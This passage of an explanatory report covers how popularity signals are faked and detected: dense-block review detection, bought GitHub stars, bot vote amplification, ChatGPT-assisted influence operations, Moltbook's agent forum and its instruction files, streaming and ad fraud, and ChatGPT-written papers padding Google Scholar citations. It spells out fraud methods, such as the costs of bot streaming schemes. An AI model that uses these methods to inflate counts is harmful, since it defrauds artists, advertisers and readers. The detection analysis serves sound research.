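1. Start with everyone. There are 50 + 200 = 250 reviews among 155 reviewers and products, for a density of 1.6.
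2. Remove the reviewer or product with the fewest reviews among those that remain. Ordinary customers go first, because they have two reviews each and the paid reviewers have five.
3. Calculate the density again, and repeat until nothing is left. When all of the ordinary customers and their products are gone, 50 reviews remain among 15 reviewers and products, for a density of 3.3. Removing a paid reviewer next would lower it to 45/14, or 3.2.
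4. Report the group with the highest density along the way, which here consists of the ten paid reviewers and their five products.

Removing one item at a time does not always find the densest group, but Hooi and colleagues proved that the group it finds is always at least half as dense.

Paid reviewers may also try to look normal by reviewing products that did not pay them. If they spread these extra reviews thinly, the original block is as dense as before and still stands out. If they all choose the same bestsellers, the bestsellers could become part of the block. FRAUDAR therefore gives each review a weight of

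1 / log(d + 5)

where d is the number of reviews the product has. A review of a product with ten reviews then counts 3.4 times as much as a review of one with 10,000.

The same measure also applies to ERC-8004. The 20 wallets on BSC and the 312 agents they rated have about 66 ratings per member, counting repeat ratings, compared with about 7 for the blockchain as a whole. This difference makes the group stand out even without information about who funded it.

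A dense block doesn't prove fraud, because honest reviewers can form one too. Members of a model-railway club, for example, may all review the same few locomotives. The method also misses an attacker who uses each account only once, since 1,000 accounts that each review the same product form a block with a density of just under 1. But this attacker has to pay for a new account for every review, which raises the manufacturing cost.

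### GitHub stars and package downloads

Programmers rely on similar counts when they choose software. On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, users can give a project a star, and many people take the total as a sign of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) searched for purchased stars with a tool called StarScout. The tool looks for accounts that do little except give a star, and for groups of accounts that star the same projects at about the same time.

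Suspected fake stars increased sharply in 2024. Most of them promoted short-lived projects that contained malware or tried to steal passwords, which endangered people who relied on star counts to choose software. Other projects bought stars to attract attention, but the fake stars helped for less than two months and then became a handicap.

The title includes the word "suspected" because StarScout finds unusual patterns, and confirming that someone bought the stars would usually take private records, such as the accounts' IP addresses. Even if 99% of the projects it identified had bought stars, about 180 would be wrongly listed. StarScout can also miss small purchases, because many steps of its search use a threshold of 50 stars, a number chosen by judgement.

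Download counts are even easier to inflate, because downloading a package does not require an account. npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, explained in 2014 that it counts every package file its servers deliver. The total includes downloads by mirrors, which copy the registry, by robots that analyse every package, and by build servers, which assemble and test software automatically. If a team's build server runs 200 times a day and fetches the package afresh each time, it adds 200 downloads a day, although only one team is using the package.

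Coding agents could create a feedback loop in download counts. An agent picks a package with many downloads, its tests download the package repeatedly, and the next agent sees a higher total. The strength of this loop depends on how agents choose packages, which is still unclear. Stars that somebody bought last week will not affect an agent that picks a package it remembers from training. If the agent searches GitHub or a package registry instead, popularity may affect the order of the results, so a fake count could influence its choice even if it never looks at the number.

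## Bot amplification of posts, votes and followers

*Bot amplification* is the use of automated accounts to make a post or a person look popular. Social platforms use likes, replies, shares and follower counts to decide which posts to show, so bots that raise these counts can also change what people see. Buying GitHub stars is similar, but a post promoted by bots on a social platform can attract thousands of genuine reactions within hours, which makes the bots hard to find.

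### How a few early votes become many

The discussion site Reddit used to publish the code that ranked its posts. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the score was

log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + time of posting in seconds / 45,000

The second term favours newer posts, and 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours. A post with ten net votes therefore ranks level with a post that has one net vote and is 12.5 hours newer. To gain another 12.5 hours, it needs 90 more votes. A post's first few votes raise its rank the most, and a small group of bots can supply them.

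Suppose Brolly's owner writes a post about the service on such a site, and ten bots upvote it in the first minute. The post rises above newer ones with only a vote or two, people see it, and 400 of them upvote it. The bots have cast about 2% of the votes, so anyone who checks a week later will find that almost all the voters are human, although most of those people would never have seen the post without the bots.

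People also tend to follow earlier votes. In a randomised experiment that Muchnik and colleagues published in 2013, a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely (cited in Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026).

*The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, a 2018 study by Chengcheng Shao and colleagues, is the best-known evidence from a large platform. They analysed 14 million Twitter messages that linked to 400,000 articles in 2016 and 2017. Likely bots were especially active just after an article from an unreliable source appeared, before it went viral, and they often mentioned users with many followers. People then reshared what the bots had posted. This sequence fits amplification, but it does not prove that the bots caused the spread, because their operators may have picked articles that would have spread widely anyway. The study also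 relied on a program that estimates how likely an account is to be a bot, and other researchers later disputed those estimates.

### Campaigns that use language models

A language model can write a thousand different comments, which removes one of the easiest ways to spot a bot network. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes an operation, probably linked to Iran, whose operators prompted ChatGPT in Persian for batches of short comments in English and Spanish. Accounts posing as residents of the target countries then posted the comments on X.

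An Iranian influence operation reached more people by placing articles in outlets with existing audiences than by trying to simulate an audience with generated comments. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described this campaign and a Russian one in its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Iranian operators generated batches of social media comments on politics, and Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these drew few likes, views or replies. The operators also invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

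OpenAI's other reports describe similar results. The company found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and concluded that the use of AI was not the decisive factor. It put another campaign, which spread false claims about leaks of ChatGPT users' data, in the lowest category of a scale for influence operations because the campaign stayed on one platform and most of its posts got little or no engagement.

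These findings may not hold for all campaigns. OpenAI mainly sees operators who use its models, and only those it catches. It also has an interest in showing that its product did little harm. Independent writers are cautious too. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but says it is still unclear whether they change public opinion.

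Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of made-up posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates before the US midterm elections. Some of the posts were AI-generated clips in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts or Cher appeared to attack Democrats. Views, like package downloads and paid music plays, are easy to inflate because they require no visible action by a named account. Inflated counts can also mislead researchers into overestimating a campaign's reach.

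### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a forum much like Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026, is meant to let only AI agents post, comment and vote, while people watch. On most other platforms, outsiders see bots mixed in with people. Most Moltbook agents use OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's files and apps and runs it at regular intervals.

Within a week, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million agents. Some of them wrote about being conscious, founded a lobster-themed religion and called for the end of humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity" and that a related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800%. Many outsiders took the numbers as a sign that a large society of independent machines had formed by itself.

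The security company Wiz then found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's main database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said he could have registered a million agents in minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*). The site did not check whether an account was an AI agent or a person with a script. Nagli concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

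Zerhoudi and colleagues seem to contradict this. In 40 days of Moltbook data, ending on 9 March, they found 106,916 X accounts listed as owners, 99.99% of which had only one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can have several X accounts. Of these owners, 98.8% still had X's default picture, and the median owner had no followers, so many could be Sybil identities. The two counts also cover different groups, because Wiz counted registered agents, most of which probably never posted. Gautam, Olstad and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Observatory Archive*, found only 175,886 agents that had posted by mid-April, 12% of the number Moltbook reported in its first week.

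The agents that did take part barely interacted. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Let There Be Claws* that the median account's first and last recorded actions were 2.48 minutes apart. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and in 85.6% of threads no comment got a reply. *Reciprocity* was 3.3%, which means that when one agent had commented on another's post, the second had commented on a post by the first in about 1 case in 30. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare this with 30 to 60% in human online communities and 22% on Twitter, although the Twitter figure measures following rather than commenting.

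Votes on Moltbook gave readers little information. Of 6.7 million comments, 97.3% had no upvotes. A post's length had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.063), while its number of comments had a moderate one (0.317), probably because posts with early votes were placed higher in the feed. The agent with the most karma, the site's reputation score, had 235,000 points and had written four posts.

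Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook. Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reports that Meta hired the two founders, did not disclose the price, and said the site would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". Wiz had published its figures five weeks earlier, so there is little reason to think the count of 1.5 million fooled Meta, but the publicity it helped create may still have made the site more attractive.

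### The file that told agents what to do

Moltbook's comment and vote counts depended heavily on a few text files. After joining the site, an OpenClaw agent regularly fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server and worked through it, a routine called a *heartbeat*. For most of the period, the checklist told agents to look at the feed and consider commenting, but it did not tell them to upvote. The many comments and lack of votes are therefore weak evidence that agents found the posts interesting but disliked the comments.

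Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the files to compare activity before and after each change.

| Date (2026) | Change to the files | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts that got a comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent | 32.9 | 4.0 |
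| 14 February | No crypto promotion in the main forum | Crypto posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| 25 February | Maths puzzles for new posts, looser rules on following | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice against posting out of habit | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

Activity changed quickly each time, and people would not halve their posting because of one new line in a help page. But there was no comparison group, and some of the changes also had other causes. After 14 February the share of posts about crypto in the main forum fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so most of the drop in crypto posts reflects a general decline in posting. After 8 February the number of new agents almost tripled, and the newcomers may have differed from earlier agents from the start. They averaged 3.57 posts on their first day although the new limit was three,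 so the site cannot have enforced it strictly.

The March version of the checklist added a step telling agents to upvote everything they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% in the four days that Zerhoudi and colleagues could observe.

### The timing test

Li tried to separate agents that acted on their own from those that a person was prompting. Before 5 February, Moltbook's files told agents to check the site every four hours or more, so Li expected an autonomous agent to post at regular intervals and a person to interrupt the rhythm. The test measures regularity with the *coefficient of variation*:

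coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

Li scored accounts by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between their posts by the mean gap. Four gaps of 4 hours each give a score of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5.2 hours, so they give a score of 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Accounts with fewer than five posts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

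Li had no ground truth, but a shutdown of about 44 hours offered a partial check. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that people who were actively prompting their agents would notice first. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

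This check is weaker than it seems. Li also reports that regular accounts made up 47.9% of those active from 3 to 6 February, and attributes this to regular accounts not needing to be reconnected and coming back before the human operators did. That contradicts the first explanation. The dates of the shutdown are also doubtful. Li's stated start and end times are 68 hours apart, or 44 hours if the shutdown began a day later. Either way, the site should have been down all day on 2 February, but Price and colleagues quote a post from that day, and Li's own data include comments from that day.

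The shutdown could also have distorted the scores it was supposed to validate. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for two days, goes silent for 44 hours, and then posts every four hours for another two days. Its posts are separated by 24 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, with a mean of 5.6 hours and a standard deviation of 7.8. Its score is 1.4, so the test classes a perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. The new heartbeat of 5 February has a similar effect. An agent that posts every four hours for two days and every half hour for the next two scores about 1.2. Li excluded gaps of less than a second but describes no correction for the shutdown or the new heartbeat.

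Another assumption is that an agent posts nearly every time it wakes. Suppose it wakes exactly on schedule and posts with probability p each time. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so

coefficient of variation = √(1 − p)

This is below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats scores 0.71, which puts it in Li's unclassified middle group even if its owner never intervenes.

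Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing the opposite way. Among the 100 most active agents that were still running in March, 99 had irregular timing. The busiest had made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person can type. The irregularity came from scripts that worked in rapid bursts with pauses in between, so irregular timing does not prove that a person was involved. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) uses sub-second timestamps to argue that three Moltbook agents have "machine signatures that rule out human puppeteering".

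The test can therefore pick out some automated accounts, but the 54.8% is not a usable estimate of human influence. The same problem affects Li's most quoted finding, that none of six viral themes, such as the lobster religion, began with a clearly autonomous account. Li could score the timing of the first account for only four themes. If 15.3% of accounts count as autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. People may well have started these themes. Li gives other reasons to think so, such as the sharp fall in posts about them after the restart, but the timing scores add little evidence.

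### Bot scores and their false positives

The timing test is one of many methods that assess accounts one at a time. The best-known on human platforms is Botometer, developed at Indiana University. It scored a Twitter account by comparing its profile, contacts, timing and wording with those of known bots and known people. Researchers often chose a threshold and counted every account above it as a bot.

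Bot counts from a classifier can be badly wrong even if the classifier is good. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots, and a classifier catches 90% of the bots while wrongly flagging 5% of the people. It flags 4,500 bots and 4,750 people, so more than half of the accounts it flags belong to people.

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (2020), Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts already known to be human or automated. The scores were imprecise, especially for accounts that tweeted in German, and they changed enough over three months to move accounts across even a cautious threshold. Botometer's developers had advised against using a simple threshold, partly because few accounts are completely automated. Both sides therefore agreed that a single threshold could not reliably count bots, but they disagreed about how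 useful the scores were for other purposes.

The 2018 study of early amplification used Botometer scores to compare groups of accounts, which is safer than counting bots because random errors would mostly make the difference between the groups harder to see. But if very active people tend both to share articles early and to get high bot scores, the study would overstate the role of bots.

### Detection by coordination

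Another approach is to check whether accounts act independently of one another, regardless of what runs them. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco et al., 2021) describes a general method for this.

1. Choose a kind of trace that accounts leave, such as the posts they share, the images they use or the times at which they act.
2. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, giving more weight to rare traces than to common ones.
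3. Keep only the links between pairs that are too similar to be a likely coincidence.
4. Examine the groups of accounts that remain connected.

If two unrelated accounts each pick 20 of 1,000 posts at random to share, they will have 0.4 posts in common on average. An overlap of 15 would be very suspicious if the posts were obscure, but not if they were among the day's 20 most popular. The method therefore gives more weight to rare traces, such as shares of obscure posts, much as FRAUDAR discounts reviews of bestsellers.

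Li used shared timing and targets to find what was probably a comment farm on Moltbook. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of the 405,707 that Li had collected up to 5 February. They mostly chose new posts with few votes, where an early comment is more visible. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and 75.6% of the gaps were under a minute. The accounts took about 12 minutes on average to reach a new post. If unconnected programs took random times with that average, only about 8% of the gaps would be under a minute.

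Programs that watch the same feed do not act at random times, however. Half of the first comments on Moltbook arrived within a minute of the post, so two unconnected programs could often comment at nearly the same time. Better evidence of a connection is that the four accounts posted nearly all of their dated comments on one day, 5 February, and that their share of comments then fell to 0.5%. Moltbook's files had limited agents to 100 comments a day since 31 January, but EnronEnjoyer wrote 46,074 in total, so the limit evidently did not stop accounts that ignored the files.

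The four accounts' 32% share is uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 2.2 million comments on the busiest day between 4 and 6 February, several times as many as Li had collected in total by then. If part of that peak came before Li's cut-off, the accounts' true share was smaller.

A detector that looked only for repeated wording would probably have missed these accounts, because their comments varied more than those of ordinary agents. Checking for repeated wording still helps against cruder operators. Gautam and colleagues found that 18.5% of the comments in their archive repeated another comment by the same account word for word.

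*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. Grimme trained classifiers to recognise messages written by a GPT model, then looked for concentrations of such messages by user, period and topic. The method recovered clear patterns from artificial campaigns that Grimme had hidden in real data. Grimme also applied it to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. There was no ground truth for the election posts, and some of the AI-written content could have come from people using chatbots to polish their own posts.

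Honest accounts can look coordinated, just as honest reviewers can form dense blocks. Agents are especially likely to look this way because thousands with different owners may follow the same checklist on the same schedule. Proving that each agent had a different human owner would show that they were not one person's bots, but their votes would be no more independent than the recommendations of the four hundred agents that read one blogger's note.

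## Music plays and advertisement views produced by bots

Music services and advertising exchanges pay for plays and views directly, so a bot operator can profit even if no person hears the song or sees the advertisement. When bots upvote a post, by contrast, people still have to see the post before anyone earns money.

### The shared pool

Most music services set aside a fixed part of their revenue for royalties and divide it according to plays. At the French service Deezer the pool is 70% of subscriber revenue, according to The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026). In simplified form, an artist receives

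payout = pool × artist's plays / all plays

Suppose the royalty pool is $1 million and people play songs 250 million times in a month, so each play earns 0.4 cents. The owner of some songs then has bots play them 10 million times. The bots account for 3.8% of the 260 million plays, so the owner collects about $38,500. An artist with a million human plays gets $3,846 instead of $4,000.

The platform pays out $1 million with or without bot plays, so the money those plays earn comes from other artists. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, makes the same point about royalty pools in its magazine.

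Paid accounts do not prevent this, because the formula gives more weight to subscribers who play more songs. If each bot account plays 636 songs a day, 524 accounts can produce the 10 million plays in a 30-day month. At $5 per account, the operator spends $2,620 to collect $38,500. A service could instead divide each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played. With Deezer's 70% share, the operator would then lose money, getting back at most $3.50 of each $5.

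### The case against Michael Smith

The rate of 636 songs a day comes from the case of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician who ran a streaming fraud from 2017 to 2024. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), he bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to use them to open accounts on services such as Spotify and Apple Music. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. They ran in browser tabs on rented cloud computers, where small scripts kept the music playing.

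In October 2017 Smith emailed himself the arithmetic:

52 cloud accounts × 20 bots × 636 songs = 661,440 plays a day

At his estimate of half a cent per play, that came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

Smith needed more songs to spread his bots' plays across, because the services took down any song that got too many. In October 2018 a distributor told him it planned to remove all of his releases. That year he began working with the head of an AI music company, who eventually supplied hundreds of thousands of songs. Smith gave them made-up titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such as "Calorie Screams".

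The indictment overstates how thinly the plays were spread. It says a billion plays across tens of thousands of songs would mean only a couple per song, but the average would be at least 10,000. The argument works better for a single day, since 661,440 plays across 200,000 songs would average about three each.

Spreading plays over more songs did not hide the accounts, because playing 636 songs a day means starting a new one every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. Smith therefore used private networks to disguise where the accounts were logging in from, and paid for the accounts with debit cards in false names. Accounts that mostly play songs nobody else plays would also form a dense block like those FRAUDAR detects among fake reviewers.

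Smith claimed in February 2024 that his music had earned $12 million from more than 4 billion plays since 2019, or about 0.3 cents per play. Between 2020 and 2023 he put $1.3 million into the debit cards, about a ninth of those earnings. In mid-2019 his two partners in the AI songs were also each getting 10% of the proceeds. Even with both expenses, producing the plays cost far less than they earned.

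He continued after one streaming service concluded in March 2019 that he was committing fraud. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that his bots produced 80.9 million plays in a single month of 2023. In spring 2023 the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes some US songwriting royalties, halted its payments to him. In response, his representatives insisted that he had written the songs himself.

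On 19 March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The indictment had put his proceeds at more than $10 million, but he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Curcio's *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case* (2026). On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). In that announcement, the department blames "super intelligence technology", an exaggerated description of browser scripts and songs that one of the songs' suppliers called "instant music".

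Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports the defence's argument that the scheme had not really affected any artists, which prosecutors disputed. The argument has some appeal because an artist with a million plays loses only $154 in the example above, which few would notice. It fails because, under the pool formula, the losses of all artists add up to everything the bots' owner collects.

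### Deezer's figures

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI-generated music, and they show uploads growing quickly.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of all tracks delivered |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Not given | 10% |
| April 2025 | About 20,000 | 18% |
| January 2026 | About 60,000 | 39% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

The October figures come from Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. AI music seems to add to human music without displacing it, because the remaining deliveries work out to about 91,000 tracks a day in April 2025 and 94,000 in January 2026.

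Fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1 to 3% of plays on Deezer, and Deezer classed up to 85% of those plays as fraudulent in 2025. Deezer (2025) had earlier put the maximum at 70%. The 85% is the highest monthly figure, but Deezer (2026) compares it with 8% for the whole catalogue over the full year. The Star misread the figure, reporting that Deezer had removed up to 85% of *fraudulent* AI plays, which would measure how much of the fraud Deezer catches.

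Fraudulent plays of AI music made up at most 85% of 3%, or less than 2.6%, of all plays. Deezer classed 8% of all plays as fraudulent, so at least two-thirds of the fraud it detected involved music that it had not identified as fully AI-generated.

Deezer concludes that people upload AI music mainly to commit fraud, but its figures cover plays, not uploads. A small number of tracks that bots play heavily could account for most of the fraudulent plays, while most of the others go unplayed. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Deezer plans to delete tracks that have gone months without a listener, as well as those linked to fraud, so it evidently has many unplayed tracks.

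Some people do listen to AI music. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track is not many, but these playlists came from real customers, many of whom probably did not know they had any AI music. In the accompanying survey, 74% of people who use streaming services thought they had none.

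### How Deezer measures AI music and fraud

Deezer needs two separate tests, one for whether a program made the music and one for whether a program played it. The first is fairly well documented. Many music generators work with a compressed version of the sound, which a *decoder* then expands into audio. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) describes the traces that decoding can leave. A common type of decoder builds the audio from small overlapping windows. If each window covers three samples and the next starts two samples later, two windows contribute to every second sample and only one to the others. This produces a faint, regular ripple that appears as evenly spaced peaks in the frequency spectrum. *MUSEBENCH* found that these peaks stand out much more clearly after a second frequency analysis, applied to the spectrum itself.

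A detector trained on real music that is mostly classical and AI music that is mostly pop could learn to recognise classical music instead of AI generation. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), a paper from Deezer's research, avoids this by compressing real songs and reconstructing them with the decoders of AI generators. Each original and its copy contain the same music, so the detector can only tell them apart by the traces the decoder leaves.

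This method does very well on test data, but *ArtifactBench* (2026) notes that Deezer warned about altered audio and unfamiliar generators. Both could make Deezer's count of AI tracks too low. Deezer's chief executive also said that partly AI-generated songs remain harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). That is one reason Deezer's figures are hard to compare with a study of all music that "used AI", reported in Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026).

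Much less is known about the second test. Deezer removes plays from the royalty pool when it detects manipulation, but its announcements do not explain how it recognises fake plays or give an error rate for the 85% figure. If the system treats a track's AI origin as a sign of fraud, the figure is also partly circular. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the figure, since it published it in the same press release that announced the sale of its AI detector.

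Estimates of the share of music plays that are fraudulent vary widely. Beatdapp, which sells fraud detection to music services and so benefits from a high estimate, has put it at 10% or more. France's Centre national de la musique, a public body, found 1 to 3% in French data from 2021, but this is a lower bound because it could count only the fraud that platforms and distributors had already detected.

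### How an automated visit becomes a billed view

In online advertising, an advertiser usually pays for each view or click, and there is no shared pool. An automated visit can produce a billed view in four steps.

1. A program opens a web page in a real browser, which runs the page's code.
2. The code asks an advertising exchange for an ad and sends it details about the page and the visitor.
3. Bidding programs working for advertisers make offers, and the exchange picks a winner in a fraction of a second.
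4. The ad loads, and a script reports that it was on screen. The usual industry standard for a display ad is that at least half of it was visible for one second.

The script measures where the ad appeared in the browser window but cannot detect whether anyone was looking at it. At $5 per thousand views, a program that opens 10,000 pages a day with four ads on each generates $200 in daily billings.

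When bots view advertisements, the advertiser loses money first, but honest websites can lose too. If one view in five is automated, an advertiser who pays $5 per thousand views pays $6.25 per thousand human views. Advertisers who know this will bid less on every site, unless they can tell which sites have the bots.

### What bidding programs learn from false clicks

False clicks do further damage because bidding programs use past clicks to decide what to buy next. Suppose an advertiser values a click at $1, and its program bids $1 times a site's click rate for each view. On a news site without bots, 1,000 people see the ad and ten click, so the program bids 1 cent per view.

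On another site, 900 of every 1,000 visitors are bots. The bots click 3% of the time, producing 27 clicks, and the 100 people produce one. The program counts 28 clicks and bids 2.8 cents per view, although a view there is worth only a tenth of a cent. It follows its data correctly and moves more of its budget from the news site to the bot site, whose owner can use the income to send more bots.

An advertiser can weaken this loop by training the program on completed sales, which cost more to fake than clicks. Sign-ups and contact forms protect less, because bots can complete them.

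### Ads served to declared bots

Many bots identify themselves by name every time they request a page. The advertising industry keeps a list of these names, so these bots should be easy to filter out, unlike disguised ones. In March 2025, the research firm Adalytics reported that exchanges had nevertheless been serving ads to self-identified bots for years, including ads for large brands and the US government. Adalytics used records from services that crawl and archive web pages, so it knew that every recorded visit was automated, a certainty most studies of fraud lack.

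The records show which ads the bots received but not which ones the advertisers paid for. DoubleVerify, one of the verification companies that Adalytics criticised, replied that it removes known bots from the billable count after the ad has been served. Measuring how much money was lost would require the advertisers' invoices. DoubleVerify later sued Adalytics for defamation. Adalytics also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells its analysis to advertisers.

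The Methbot case is a good reason to distrust vendors' estimates of losses. In 2016 the security company White Ops estimated that this network of fake video viewers was earning $3 million to $5 million a day. US prosecutors later said that its operator, Aleksandr Zhukov, had made businesses pay more than $7 million for fake views over more than two years. At White Ops' rate, the network would have earned that in about two days. The gap is several hundredfold, which is unlikely to be explained by the possibility that prosecutors counted only what they could prove.

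### AI crawlers and browsing agents in audience figures

AI companies now send many more bots to websites, to collect text and to answer users' questions. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported in early 2026 that AI bots made about one in 31 visits to its customers' sites in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in 200 at the start of that year. TollBit benefits from a high figure, and its customers are mostly publishers that AI companies have reason to visit, so the ratio may not hold for the web as a whole.

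Whether a bot adds to a site's audience figures depends on how the site counts visits. A server log records every request, including those from a crawler that only downloads text. Most audience-measurement tools miss such a crawler because they count a visit only when the browser runs a script on the page. The crawler also triggers no ads. A browsing agent that controls an ordinary browser does run the script, so it can add to both the visitor count and the number of ads served, even if its owner has no interest in inflating either.

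Such a visit can have an honest purpose and still produce a misleading ad view. If a person asks an agent to compare six tents from six shops, each shop has a real potential customer. But any ads on those pages were shown only to the agent, and an advertiser who pays for them as human views has been overcharged.

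## Citations, AI-written papers and AI-written peer reviews

A *citation* is a reference in one research paper to another, and many people take a paper's citation count as a sign of how useful other researchers found it. A high count can help an author win a job or a grant, although nobody pays authors for each citation the way music services pay for each play.

For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues surveyed staff at ten of the world's highest-ranked universities. Most of the 574 who replied said they consider citations when they evaluate candidates. Of those, over 60% get citation counts mainly from Google Scholar, Google's search engine for research. Fewer than 2% of the people contacted replied, so the true shares could be quite different.

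Programs use citation counts too. Academic search engines use them to order results, and language models that suggest references seem to favour researchers who are already prominent. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at papers containing references that a language model had probably invented. Even the genuine references in these papers went to more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in similar papers. Language models may have suggested these genuine references, but the papers also tend to have inexperienced authors, who may know only the famous names.

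### Generated papers that cite one author

Google Scholar automatically adds papers it finds online. In *The Google Scholar Experiment*, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013) planted false papers and found that Google Scholar counted the citations in them. Ibrahim and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with a language model.

1. They had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news and listed an invented researcher at an invented university as the author. The papers cited only this researcher's work.
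2. They uploaded the papers to servers that host *preprints*, papers that authors release before peer review. Authorea and OSF accepted them after two days, and ResearchGate accepted them instantly. The team could not open an account at arXiv, the largest preprint server, which required an institutional email address or an endorsement from another scientist.
3. Google Scholar credited the researcher with 380 citations and ranked this person 36th among scientists working on fake news.

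Twenty papers that each cite the other 19 would produce 380 citations and give their author an *h-index* of 19, which means that 19 papers have at least 19 citations each. Google Scholar displayed that same h-index. The real pattern must have been slightly different, because some of the references were to papers that nobody had written. Google Scholar also listed those papers and counted the citations to them.

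Authorea deleted the papers two weeks later, but their citations stayed on the researcher's profile. A cheat could therefore upload papers, wait for Google Scholar to count their citations, and then remove the evidence. The team also examined five real researchers with suspicious records and found that 32% of the papers citing those researchers had disappeared from the servers that hosted them.

Buying citations also works. Ibrahim and colleagues bought 50 for their invented researcher from a company that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". The citations came from five papers, four of them in one special issue of a chemistry journal, although they discussed political issues. The purchase proves that a market exists but not how large it is. Google may have tightened its checks since.

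The team proposed the *c²-index* to spot bulk citations. It is the largest number n such that n papers each cite a scientist at least n times. Few scientists score above 10, but the five suspicious researchers scored between 23 and 45. Some Nobel laureates also score over 40 because many papers cite a lot of their work, but those papers supply only a small part of their citations. The index is therefore more useful when combined with the share of a scientist's citations that come from such papers.

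A seller with 100 customers could evade this test by citing each customer once per paper, which would keep every customer's c²-index at 1. But the same 100 names would appear together in many bibliographies. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this pattern in the journal that had supplied most of the citations they bought. They linked papers that shared references and found several clusters, including eight papers that all cited the same 33 works by one author.

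### How CIDRE looks for citation rings

Journals have a similar incentive, because libraries and authors judge them by their *impact factor*, the average number of citations received in a given year by the papers a journal published in the previous two years. Some groups of journals, called *citation rings* or cartels, raise their impact factors by citing one another heavily. Heavy mutual citation alone is not enough to identify a ring, because journals in the same field cite one another more than they cite outsiders.

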